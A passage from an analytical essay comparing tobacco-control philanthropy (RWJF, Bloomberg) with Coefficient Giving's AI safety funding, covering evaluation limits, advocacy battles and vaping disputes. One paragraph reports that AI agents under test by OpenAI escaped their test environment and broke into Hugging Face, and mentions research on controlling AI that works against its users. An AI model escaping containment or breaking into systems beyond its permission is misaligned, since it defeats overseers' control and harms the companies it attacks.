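Part of the modelled effect had other causes. When cigarette companies settled lawsuits by state attorneys general in 1998, they raised their prices to cover the payments. Without that price rise, Chaloupka's total falls from 5.3 million fewer smokers to just under 4 million, so the settlement accounts for about a quarter of the effect. The rest includes the effects of federal as well as state taxes.

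Even the state tax increases are weaker evidence of the coalitions' effect than they seem. From 2000 to 2009, 46 states and the District of Columbia raised cigarette taxes, and the average state tax rose by 92 cents a pack, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *CDC Report*. Some of these increases came when many states were short of revenue after the 2001 recession. Comparing states with and without coalitions would help show whether the coalitions made a difference, but RWJF funded them in 48 states, which leaves only two for comparison.

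The federal government had the same difficulty with its own programme. The National Cancer Institute spent $165 million on ASSIST, a trial of tobacco control in 17 states during the 1990s. By 1994 RWJF and the Centers for Disease Control were funding similar work inside and outside those states, so each funder was paying for tobacco control in states that the others needed as controls. According to *Study Shows Strong Tobacco Control Programs and Policies Can Lower Smoking Rates*, this overlap made the effect of ASSIST harder to measure.

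Researchers can still ask whether states that got more money did better. Chaloupka led a study of this kind, which RWJF funded in 2001, according to *Tracking Tobacco Legislation*. His team coded more than 40,000 newspaper articles about tobacco, sorted state bills by subject and surveyed state programmes three times between 2000 and 2004. Chaloupka, Tworek and colleagues reported that funding had "appreciable impacts on key policy outcomes". The programme's results report more cautiously describes associations between greater support and stronger smoke-free laws, higher taxes and lower cigarette consumption.

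RWJF chose whom to fund by competition, which makes the effect of its funding hard to isolate. A state with capable organisers and a friendly legislature would tend to submit a better proposal, and would also tend to pass more laws whether or not it won the grant. The 2011 evaluators ran their own correlation and couldn't link RWJF's funding to particular taxes or smoke-free laws. They could link only the overall rise in the number of state laws to the overall level of support, but both grew during the 1990s, so they would correlate even if the funding had no effect.

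Chaloupka got an early RWJF grant for research on prices, led the RWJF-funded study of the coalitions and then modelled the benefits for the RWJF-funded evaluation. This means the same foundation paid for the evidence behind the policy, the campaign for the policy and the main assessments of the campaign. His estimates aren't wrong for that reason. He was an obvious person to ask, and the evidence that price affects smoking does not rest on his work alone. Still, a reader should want someone independent of the foundation and its grantees to have checked the results.

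The evaluators first tried to divide the credit in proportion to each funder's spending, but concluded that nobody could divide it. They wrote that doing so would be like declaring how much of a winning football team's score was due to the coach.

That analogy is fair, but it can excuse too much. Suppose a tax needed research, a coalition and lobbying money, each paid for by a different funder, and would have failed if any one had been missing. Each funder can truthfully say that the tax would not have passed without it, and the claims add up to 300 percent, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit. But a new philanthropist deciding whether to copy RWJF needs to know how many of the taxes would have passed if RWJF had stayed out of tobacco. That question does have an answer, though nobody knows it.

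This uncertainty matters a great deal for the evaluation's most quotable number. It reported that RWJF spent $29 for each potential year of life saved. The calculation divides the foundation's whole $700 million by all of the benefits:

$700 million ÷ $29 ≈ 24 million years of life

With 2.1 million deaths prevented, that comes to about 11.5 years per death, which is plausible, but it means the $29 per year of life must include deaths prevented as late as 2063. If one counts only the roughly 60,000 deaths prevented by 2010, at the same 11.5 years each, the cost is about $1,000 per year of life.

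The $29 also credits RWJF with everything its partners did, although it leaves out what they spent. If RWJF was responsible for only a share of the effect, one has to divide by that share:

- at 50 percent, $29 ÷ 0.5 = $58
- at 10 percent, $29 ÷ 0.1 = $290
- at 1 percent, $29 ÷ 0.01 = $2,900

The case that RWJF spent its money well would hold even if the $29 estimate were a hundred times too low, because $2,900 for a year of life is still cheap by the standards of American medicine. But it would fail if the taxes and smoking bans would have come at about the same time anyway, and the evaluation doesn't rule that out.

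Admirers of the foundation sometimes give it credit that the dates don't support. Congress passed the Synar Amendment, which required states to ban tobacco sales to minors, in July 1992. That was six months after RWJF's trustees approved their first policy research programme and before any SmokeLess States coalition existed. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* nonetheless includes the amendment among the changes that RWJF's money hastened.

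In 2013, the people who went on to build Open Philanthropy had someone examine what RWJF's campaign had achieved. The resulting rough draft, dated July and signed only with the initials BJS, supplies much of the detail above. BJS reviewed RWJF's evaluations, then checked the standard histories of the tobacco wars for mentions of the foundation.

The evaluations made strong claims but rarely explained how a grant had led to a law. One described a coalition that "contributed to" a smoke-free ordinance in Helena, Montana, without saying what the coalition had done or whether the ordinance would have passed without it. The evaluations quoted movement leaders who called RWJF's support indispensable, but hardly anyone in government who could explain the outcome of a vote. The histories were little help. Richard Kluger's *Ashes to Ashes* mentions RWJF once, in its afterword. RWJF does not appear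 in the index of a book on California's tobacco battles by Stanton Glantz, a prominent critic of the foundation, and Edith Balbach.

These omissions are limited evidence. Kluger's book came out soon after the largest grants began, and political historians often overlook who funded the organizations involved. The draft also relied partly on indexes, and the experts approached for help had not replied. It recommended studying state by state how the coalitions had changed policy, which is still the right way to settle the matter.

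On the whole, RWJF's record supports a modest version of the view that one large funder can coordinate a field. It created programs that complemented each other, and campaigns that used them won a great deal. It is unknown how much less they would have won if the funding had been scattered.

### What common funding has built in AI safety

Coefficient Giving has been expanding its own field very quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

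Coefficient Giving spends some of its money on training people. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, the Horizon fellowships place technology specialists in Washington, and the funder's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance invites applications from training and mentorship programmes. Larger sums go to organisations that study or test AI systems. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and publishes the results, is getting $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received in the previous four. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of an AI system that might be working against its users, is to get more than $70 million over two years.

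Redwood's work in the summer of 2026 is probably the best example so far of what this kind of funding can do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems. (The grant in the title dates from November 2025.) Nobody could have recruited and trained such people after the break-in. They were available because a funder had paid for them in advance, when it was unclear what they would be needed for. However, they also needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, which a grant cannot buy.

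Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It will receive $108 million outright and another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient is initially its only funder. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

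A typical Coefficient grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety twelve days after the first conversation. It is hard to imagine a group of small donors agreeing on such a plan in that time. But moving this fast is risky when a field has few other funders to catch a mistake.

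Coefficient Giving also recruits people to found new AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a call launched in September 2026 that uses talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The argument for it is that every dangerous industry needs safety institutions, such as accident investigators in aviation and auditors in finance, and that AI has only begun to acquire them. RWJF reasoned similarly when it set up a national press office for tobacco control, which had none.

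RWJF's economists, coalitions and press office were all useful in the fight over the same tax bill. Coefficient's grantees share a funder and a general worry, but a mathematics institute and a training course do not obviously need each other to succeed. They may turn out to be complements, for instance if trainees go on to staff the evaluators and the evaluators' findings persuade legislators, but so far this is more a plausible plan than a record of results.

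### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

The 2025 defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws looks at first like a counterpart to the eight preemption fights that SmokeLess States won. The House of Representatives approved the ten-year moratorium in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. House and Senate leaders and the White House had initially backed the moratorium, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban*.

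AI safety money funded one of the groups that opposed the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, says it helped organise more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators against the moratorium and collected 25,000 petitions from voters. MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI also held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers in the week before the vote. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a two-year, $3 million grant, made before the fight began. ARI also lists the Omidyar Network and several individuals among its donors and says it operates independently of them all.

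But the opposition was far wider than anything one funder had built. CalMatters (2025) reported that it included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. The attorneys general had reason to oppose the bill without any grant, because it would have stopped them from enforcing their own states' laws.

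A second organiser, Demand Progress (2025), which campaigns against corporate power, says it led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and prompted over 100,000 people to contact Congress about AI policy. The two coalitions may have overlapped heavily, so their sizes can't be added together. Even without ARI, senators would probably have received a letter with a very long list of signatures. Other money was also available for such work. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* names ten foundations that had joined together to fund work on AI, including Ford, Mozilla and Open Society but not Coefficient.

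The lopsided vote is also a poor guide to what decided the outcome. Democrats held 47 seats, so if they all voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already spoken against it, and Susan Collins sponsored the amendment with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and the Democrat Maria Cantwell (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025). On that count, Blackburn may well have been the fourth Republican needed, and the amendment would have passed without the other 48.

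Blackburn had agreed to a compromise two days earlier. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws that protect children online or people's names, images and likenesses. Critics pointed out that states would have to show that even these laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and she abandoned the deal (Axios, 2025). She was concerned about children and performers, and neither group is a particular focus of AI safety funders.

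Pressure from the right also seems to have mattered. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis attacked the moratorium as a gift to technology companies, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the fight as part of a wider split in Trump's coalition between populists and Silicon Valley libertarians. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, relays a claim that Bannon's programme helped change Blackburn's mind, though the claim is somewhat less credible because it flatters Bannon.

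In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz argues that the opposition that killed the moratorium had essentially nothing to do with the dangers that worry him most. His view is more telling because he wanted the moratorium to fail and might have been glad to credit his own side.

Brad Carson, ARI's president, gave what is probably the best explanation for the coalition, which is that the moratorium threatened so many different laws that it mobilised opponents who had little else in common. Open Philanthropy's money helped one competent organiser gather names and put Republican legislators in front of reporters. That may have made a small difference, but it does not explain the coalition.

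This also calls for a little more caution in crediting the tobacco coalitions with the eight victories over preemption. City councils had their own reasons to resist bills that would take away their powers, and the programme report doesn't describe what the councils did.

### What nobody has measured

Coefficient describes its spending figures as "a proxy" for the number of good opportunities it is finding. That is reasonable, but its update on a billion-dollar year contains no measure of results. Despite its flawed evaluations, SmokeLess States could at least report cigarette taxes in cents per pack, the number of states with smoke-free laws and the share of teenagers who smoked.

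Several comparable measures would be feasible for AI safety. A training programme could follow the people it accepted and those it narrowly rejected, and compare what they were doing five years later. Evaluators could report how many dangerous behaviours they found before a model's release and how often the company delayed or changed the model as a result. An interviewer could ask legislators whose votes on a law were in doubt who had persuaded them, ideally before the people involved had settled on accounts that flattered themselves. The 2013 draft recommended something similar for tobacco.

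The final outcome is much harder to measure in AI safety than in tobacco control. Statisticians can count the people tobacco kills each year, and Chaloupka could draw on decades of research on how smokers respond to price. AI safety groups mainly want to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If it never happens, that could be because the grants worked or because the danger was smaller than the funder believed, and researchers have no equivalent of SimSmoke to tell the two apart.

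## Who decides which strategies get funded

Campaigners had passed hundreds of local smoking ordinances before RWJF took up tobacco, so the foundation did not invent the strategy of changing laws. But a funder can control the agenda even when other people had the ideas first, because it decides which ideas get staff. That power is easiest to see where a funder and much of the movement wanted different things.

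### RWJF's policy-only rule

From 2000, RWJF funded the SmokeLess States coalitions only for policy work. Coalitions that wanted to keep teaching in schools had to find other funding.

Some coalitions had already shown that policy work could succeed. Alaska, Hawaii and Washington were among the first states to get grants. By 1997 their cigarette taxes were $1, 80 cents and 82.5 cents a pack, among the highest in the country, according to Open Philanthropy's draft history. That was three years before the rule and about a year after the trustees first pushed the coalitions towards advocacy. RWJF seems to have required the other grantees to do what its best ones were already doing.

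A drawback of the 2000 rule is that much of the programme in Tucson would probably not have qualified. The coalition there combined new laws and school rules with media coverage in a campaign aimed at seventh and eighth graders. The share of them who smoked fell from 20 percent in 1996 to 13.1 percent in 2000. The evaluators put the cost at $3,789 for each teenager who quit or never started, a little less than the $4,270 per quitter they cited for treating smokers under federal guidelines. They had no control group, and teenage smoking was falling nationwide for part of that period, so the campaign may have achieved less than this, but it was still reasonable to try.

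RWJF kept funding treatment through other programmes, including pilot studies with pregnant smokers, and spent $86 million on it from 1995. The rule therefore partly just moved work from one part of the foundation's budget to another. But the foundation chose that division and the coalitions had to accept it, which makes the rule the clearest example of agenda control in RWJF's record. It also seems to have been a good decision, since taxes and smoke-free laws have better evidence behind them than most school programmes.

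### The 1997 settlement talks

By the mid-1990s state attorneys general were suing the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 1997 Matthew Myers, then a vice president of the RWJF-funded National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined negotiations between the two sides. Under the deal they announced that June, the companies would have paid $368.5 billion over 25 years, restricted their marketing and accepted regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. In return they would have gained protection, which only Congress could grant, from class-action suits and from punitive damages for past conduct.

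Many advocates opposed any negotiation with the industry and heavily criticised the Center for taking part. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, was among the most prominent. He and his allies thought that lawsuits were the movement's best weapon and that Myers had no mandate to bargain them away. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran of the movement, is more sympathetic to Myers in his book about these events, *Smoke in Their Eyes*. He treats the outcome as a missed opportunity for which the movement's quarrelling leaders share the blame.

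The Senate made the bill tougher on the companies, the companies turned against it, and it failed in 1998. The attorneys general then reached the smaller Master Settlement Agreement. It banned cartoon characters in cigarette advertising but gave the Food and Drug Administration no authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority only in 2009, after a decade of campaigning by the Center and others. Most of the movement came to see the settlement as a major disappointment, according to the draft history. Glantz's side could at least point out that the companies had not won protection from private lawsuits.

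There is no public sign that RWJF told Myers to negotiate. By many accounts, the White House used the Center as its representative in the talks. But RWJF had made the Center an obvious choice by funding it and recruiting the field's main organisations to take part. If the Center had not existed, the White House would probably have found somebody else, perhaps from the American Cancer Society, so RWJF may have affected who negotiated but not whether anyone did.

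RWJF renewed the Center's grant in 1999, for a larger sum, rather than penalising it. An opponent of the talks could fairly complain that the foundation's largest grantee had taken a side on the movement's most divisive question, even if RWJF itself never did.

### Bloomberg's fixed list

Bloomberg's grants abroad mainly support MPOWER, a set of six measures that the World Health Organization published in 2008 with his financial help. The letters stand for monitoring tobacco use, protecting people from smoke, offering help to quit, warning about the dangers, enforcing bans on advertising, and raising taxes.

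These measures come from a treaty that governments adopted in 2003, three years before Bloomberg's first large pledge. The treaty also covers work that is not on the list, such as stopping cigarette smuggling and helping tobacco farmers find other livelihoods, and it includes harm reduction in tobacco control. So a health ministry that wants help with a tobacco tax knows where to apply, but a group that works with farmers has to persuade the donor that its project belongs on the list or look for money elsewhere.

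Filter's *Will New Bloomberg Funds Spread Vape Bans in Low-Income Countries?*, written by a harm-reduction activist in Mumbai, collects complaints that these policies ignore local conditions. Joseph Magero, who chairs an African consumer group, says Bloomberg Philanthropies offers grants in return for policy changes. Michelle Minton of the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, argues that in countries with little charitable money some groups will change their priorities to qualify for grants, which is the monopsony problem on a national scale.

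Much of this is a dispute about e-cigarettes, which nearly all the critics in the article want smokers to be able to buy. But part of the complaint does not depend on e-cigarettes. Offering help to quit is much harder in a country with few public clinics. In India, more people chew tobacco or smoke hand-rolled bidis than smoke cigarettes, so a campaign designed around cigarettes would miss most of the people who need it. Magero also says that smoking rates keep rising in Africa, although 44 countries there have ratified the treaty.

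Bloomberg's defenders reply that these measures have the best evidence. Economists have found that higher prices reduce smoking in both poor and rich countries, and in Chaloupka's US model prices accounted for about 70 percent of the fall in the number of smokers. Magero's point about Africa does not count against this evidence, because a government can ratify a treaty without raising a tax. A funder also has some reason to distrust appeals to local conditions, because any cigarette company facing a tax increase can argue that its country is a special case.

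This reply is convincing for most countries and most of the list. It doesn't help a local group that is an exception and has almost no other large donor to approach. Any mistake in the list will also tend to affect many places at once.

### How Coefficient Giving finds its grantees

Coefficient Giving has no equivalent of MPOWER, but according to its *Grantmaking Process*, its staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls. Typically, an investigator notices a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, which takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Senior staff then usually decide within a week or two.

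Good Ventures or another outside body still has to approve the payment. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that pass Coefficient's own decision receive money, but donors' preferences can matter before that decision. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and the staff took such proposals to other donors they advise. If staff expect every available donor to refuse a proposal, it never passes Coefficient's own decision and is not counted in the 99.5 percent figure.

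Sometimes the staff design the organisation too. In what they call active grantmaking, they decide what the field lacks, headhunt a founder and persuade that person to take the money. The head of Coefficient's AI governance team describes the practice in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Founders are not quite like employees, because they can reshape the project around their own views. The field's gaps include policy advocacy in many neglected countries, and the team attributes the gaps to funders receiving few promising applications for most of the work they would like to see.

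That may well be true, but the funder has somewhat influenced how many people apply. In older guidance, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals and might not answer them. Somebody with a plan for a protest group would have had little reason to write it up. And a funder that finds people through its own network will probably find strategies that the network already likes.

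### Which kinds of advocacy it pays for

Tuna and Moskovitz's AI giving extends to policy advocacy "and even lobbying", according to Forbes India, and Coefficient says it can support projects that involve lobbying. Few such grants appear in the public record. For *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, reviewed the published grants of seven AI safety funders and found that Open Philanthropy had listed only one grant to a 501(c)(4), the one to ARI.

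The picture below is mostly from 2025.

| Kind of advocacy | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Broad advocacy in Washington (ARI) | $3 million grant | Omidyar Network; individual donors |
| Strict federal licensing of AI (Center for AI Policy) | Declined to fund it | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Lightspeed Grants; private donors |
| State laws on AI safety (Encode, Secure AI Project) | No listed grant | Encode: Future of Life Institute and Survival and Flourishing Fund; Secure AI Project was seeking individual donors |
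| Lobbying on chip security (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) | No listed grant | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| A halt to advanced AI, through protest and local member groups (PauseAI US) | No listed grant | Seeking donors; one reader of the former employee's post says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports PauseAI |
| Right-of-centre policy advocacy | Recommends grants, but Good Ventures will not pay for some of them | Other donors whom Coefficient advises |
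| Elections (the Public First network of political committees) | No listed grant; charitable foundations may not pay for campaigns | Anthropic; individual donors |

Some grants may not be listed, and political grants are the most likely to be left out. The law also explains part of the pattern, because many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups. The former employee estimates that this prevents these groups from receiving about 38 percent of American giving. Founders Pledge, another adviser to rich donors, excludes such groups, and the Long-Term Future Fund does not seem to have supported any.

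The same author guesses that direct advocacy gets about 2.5 percent of AI safety money, or $20 million a year out of $800 million. The author's 90 percent range for the share is 1 to 15 percent, and total funding could be from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy might get as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million a year.

RWJF looks far more generous to advocacy by comparison. State coalitions and the National Center got about 28 percent of its tobacco money:

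($100 million + $95 million) ÷ $700 million ≈ 28%

But the 2.5 percent covers lobbying and the 501(c)(4) groups that do it, while RWJF's 28 percent paid for organising, press work and training. RWJF's share of lobbying alone was zero. It's quite possible that AI safety funders also pay for a good deal of policy and press work that the 2.5 percent leaves out.

Stricter positions do have a funder. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several groups that Open Philanthropy's public list omits, and the Future of Life Institute has its own lobbying arm and a very large grant from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mowshowitz has recommended grants for Tallinn's fund three times. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave low priority to training new people, partly because he expected others to pay for it, and saw most value in groups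 that influence governments and AI companies. Tallinn's fund therefore spends money where Open Philanthropy does not, as one would hope a second funder would.

The fund's small size limits what it can support. Its 89 grants in 2025 averaged about $390,000, less than a quarter of Coefficient's average. Mowshowitz reports that many of the good applicants were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them.

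### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) depended on these smaller funders. It started with money from Lightspeed Grants, a small grant programme, and from private donors, and was already short of funds when it introduced itself in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. It wanted Congress to license advanced AI systems, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted milder bills on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. Over two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides, and according to the former employee, congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills.

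In 2025 CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that its traditional donors had not provided funding and that it would shut down within 30 days unless it found new money. It later shut down. In a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the field had its priorities backwards. By his estimate it had three researchers for every advocate. He thinks the basic research is largely done, and that many good proposals now have nobody to turn them into bills. He sees AI companies' strong incentives to take risks as the main obstacle, and thinks research can do very little to change those incentives without people who can win votes.

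Green-Lowe suspects that funders prefer research because most of their staff used to do it. To test this, he reviewed the public profiles of staff at five AI safety funders. He found one person with definite political advocacy experience, five borderline cases, ten people with a little experience, and fifteen whose background was mainly research. After splitting the borderline cases evenly and giving small weights to minor experience, he arrived at 19 researchers for every 5 political experts.

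That ratio falls to 2.2 if all five borderline people count as political experts, and rises to 8.6 if they all count as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way. But this doesn't show that their backgrounds caused the spending pattern, because a funder that had already decided to support research would have good reason to hire people who could judge it.

The simplest reply to Green-Lowe is that CAIP did not deserve the funding. His former colleague at first assumed that funders were broadly against advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. CAIP had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and two members of its founding team left early after disagreements about its direction.

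Funders also have a legitimate reason to be stricter with lobbyists than with researchers. Bad research mostly wastes money, while bad lobbying can make an issue partisan or help pass a poor law, and Congress seldom repeals laws. The former employee accepts this reasoning but thinks funders have become too strict, since AI will become a political issue whether or not safety groups take part.

Open Philanthropy's policy staff have also said that they put most of their money into training people and into basic knowledge because they were unsure how large the various risks from AI are and what would reduce them. The history of tobacco control makes this reasoning easier to accept. RWJF could go from its first policy studies to funding state coalitions in about two years because scientists had established decades earlier that cigarettes kill. Nobody has comparable evidence that advanced AI will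 cause a catastrophe. However, Moskovitz and Tuna had been funding AI work for about ten years when CAIP closed, and anyone who expects dangerous systems within five years, as Green-Lowe's side tends to, will want to know when the research phase is supposed to end.

Several large grantmakers declined to support CAIP, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed it more than once, so its closure was not one funder's veto. The case suggests that a small funder can keep an unfashionable strategy going for a year or two but has trouble sustaining it alone. The larger funders may have seen the gap themselves. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June.

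### The Great American AI Act

A shortage of advocacy groups can also narrow the range of tactics. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that this has happened in Washington. His example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) presented in 2026. It would have written the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

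Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of preemption. ARI also ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the ads left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks the groups expect Congress to have to offer better terms as states pass more laws and voters pay more attention to AI, so they see reason to defeat any early deal. They are also committed to the allies who helped them beat the moratorium in 2025. Labour unions, child-safety groups and populists would mostly refuse to give up state laws on their own concerns in return for rules about catastrophic risk. A safety group that needs these allies can't easily accept such a bargain, even if it likes the safety provisions.

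He does not consider any of this unreasonable for a single organisation, but he objects that nearly every group with money and experienced staff has chosen the same strategy. A member of Congress who cares about AI safety but wants a different compromise will find hardly anyone in the movement to support it, and may conclude from Trahan's experience that attempting such a compromise leads to hostile advertising.

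Leicht admits that he liked the Trahan-Obernolte draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The preemption that tobacco coalitions long fought typically threatened strong local ordinances without putting an equally strong state law in their place. The draft, at least as Leicht describes it, offered real federal regulation in return for preemption, so the coalitions' fight is weak support for the groups that opposed it. The draft was more like the 1997 tobacco deal. The advocates who turned that deal down waited twelve years for federal regulation of cigarettes, though they kept the right to sue.

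Leicht blames the lack of breadth on the small number of groups, not on Coefficient, and the evidence mostly supports him. Nothing public suggests that Open Philanthropy conveyed a view on preemption with its grant to ARI, and the unions in ARI's coalition existed long before there was any AI safety money. Contrary to the channeling thesis, dominant funders also don't seem to push their grantees reliably towards moderation. RWJF's main grantee joined the 1997 compromise while outsiders opposed it, but in 2026 a group with money from the dominant funder was among the loudest opponents of a compromise.

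Leicht writes that when Anthropic decided to spend money on politics, only a few established 501(c)(4) groups were run by credible political operatives. A lack of training contributed to this shortage. By the former CAIP employee's count, more than ten fellowships and similar programmes trained people for AI safety research, and none trained them to go directly into advocacy. Most of the field's advocates already had at least ten years' experience, so younger people had few ways in. Coefficient's predecessor helped fund this emphasis on research training, though it also seemed open to proposals for an organisation that would train advocates.

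Coefficient probably did not choose the tactic that Leicht criticises, but its earlier grants helped determine how many groups could try another one. More money for advocacy might still not have produced the group he has in mind. CAIP would have been an obvious candidate for that money, but it wanted a federal licensing system, so it might well have found the Trahan-Obernolte draft too weak.

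## Whether grantees can disagree with their funder

Bloomberg's campaign against e-cigarettes is the best-documented test of whether grantees can disagree with a dominant funder. Many respected tobacco scientists think his position is wrong, and the American cancer, heart and lung charities had to choose a side while receiving his money.

An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine and flavouring into a vapour that the user inhales, without burning tobacco. The devices became popular in the United States after 2015, when the company Juul began advertising them in ways that appealed to young people. In September 2019 Bloomberg and Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids announced a three-year, $160 million campaign against teenage vaping. The three charities and the Truth Initiative joined them in calling for a national ban on flavoured e-cigarettes, and five states banned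 these products in the following months. Bloomberg had committed $300 million to this work by the end of 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco* (2023).

### What the scientists disagree about

Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, mainly because of chemicals in smoke other than nicotine. Most experts and government agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, consider vaping safer than smoking, though nobody yet knows its long-term effects. The main dispute is about what to do with a product that may help adults stop smoking but also attracts teenagers who have never smoked.

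Supporters of harm reduction focus first on adult smokers. Kenneth Warner, a former dean of public health at the University of Michigan, and his colleague David Mendez added data on vaping to their computer model of American smoking and found that e-cigarettes would save more lives than they take under all but the worst assumptions. The journalist Marc Gunther reports in *Philanthro-colonialism* that fifteen former presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco argued in 2021 that the potential benefits to adult smokers deserve as much attention as the risks to young people.

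National figures give this side some support. The British government encourages smokers to switch to vaping, and by 2021 nearly 2 million of Britain's 3.2 million vapers had stopped smoking completely. In the United States, the number of adults who smoked fell from 34 million to 28 million between 2019 and 2023, while the number who vaped rose from 11 million to 15 million. Neither set of figures shows how many people would have quit anyway, and some of the new American vapers had probably never smoked.

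Bloomberg's allies begin their case with teenage vaping. In 2020 about one in five American high-school students had vaped in the previous month, and about one in fifteen vaped frequently. Neal Benowitz, a leading expert on nicotine, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that nobody knows whether vaping harms the adolescent brain but that the concern is legitimate. Rose Marie Robertson of the American Heart Association was certain that it does. Laura Crotty Alexander, a physician who had hoped that e-cigarettes would help her patients quit, came to support a ban on flavours after seeing new evidence of harm. Myers argues that the damage to children far outweighs any documented benefit to adults.

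The two sides often interpret the same data differently. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, and the Truth Initiative puts their odds of becoming smokers within a year at seven times those of other young people. But teenagers who try one risky thing tend to try others, so many who vape might have smoked anyway. If vaping led large numbers of teenagers to cigarettes, one would expect teenage smoking to have risen as vaping spread, but it fell throughout the 2010s. The largest yearly rise in vaping, in 2013–14, coincided with the largest percentage fall in smoking among high-school seniors in more than 40 years of one government-funded survey. This counts against the theory, though smoking might have fallen even faster without e-cigarettes.

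Some claims on Bloomberg's side were wrong. Bloomberg suggested on television that vaping could lower a child's IQ by 10 or 15 points, which no reputable scientist believes. A journal retracted a 2019 study by Stanton Glantz that linked vaping to heart attacks, because some of the heart attacks had happened before the patients started vaping. These mistakes don't refute more careful concerns such as Benowitz's.

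Flavour bans have had mixed results. After Massachusetts banned all flavoured tobacco sales in 2020, tobacco sales there fell by about 24 percent, judging by tax receipts, but grew in all five neighbouring states. By late 2023 flavour bans covered nearly 40 percent of the country, and several academic studies had linked them to higher cigarette sales. By then, teenage vaping had fallen by more than 60 percent from its 2019 peak.

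The critics seem to be right that doctors and charities should tell adult smokers that vaping is less dangerous than smoking. It is harder to say whether flavour bans do more good than harm, because that depends on how many adults go back to cigarettes and how one weighs them against teenagers who never start using nicotine.

### Whether money changed the charities' advice

The American Cancer Society used to tell visitors to its website that switching completely to e-cigarettes was "preferable to continuing to smoke combustible products". By March 2021 it was telling them not to use e-cigarettes to quit. Other anti-smoking charities that had cautiously recommended e-cigarettes to people who couldn't stop smoking also reversed their advice. The cancer, heart and lung charities all had grants from Bloomberg Philanthropies, directly or through the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

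| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Juul launches |
| 2018 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the surgeon general call youth vaping an epidemic |
| 2018 | Altria, the largest American cigarette company, buys 35 percent of Juul for $12.8 billion |
| 2018–2019 | Bloomberg gives $9.4 million of his own money to two ballot campaigns in San Francisco |
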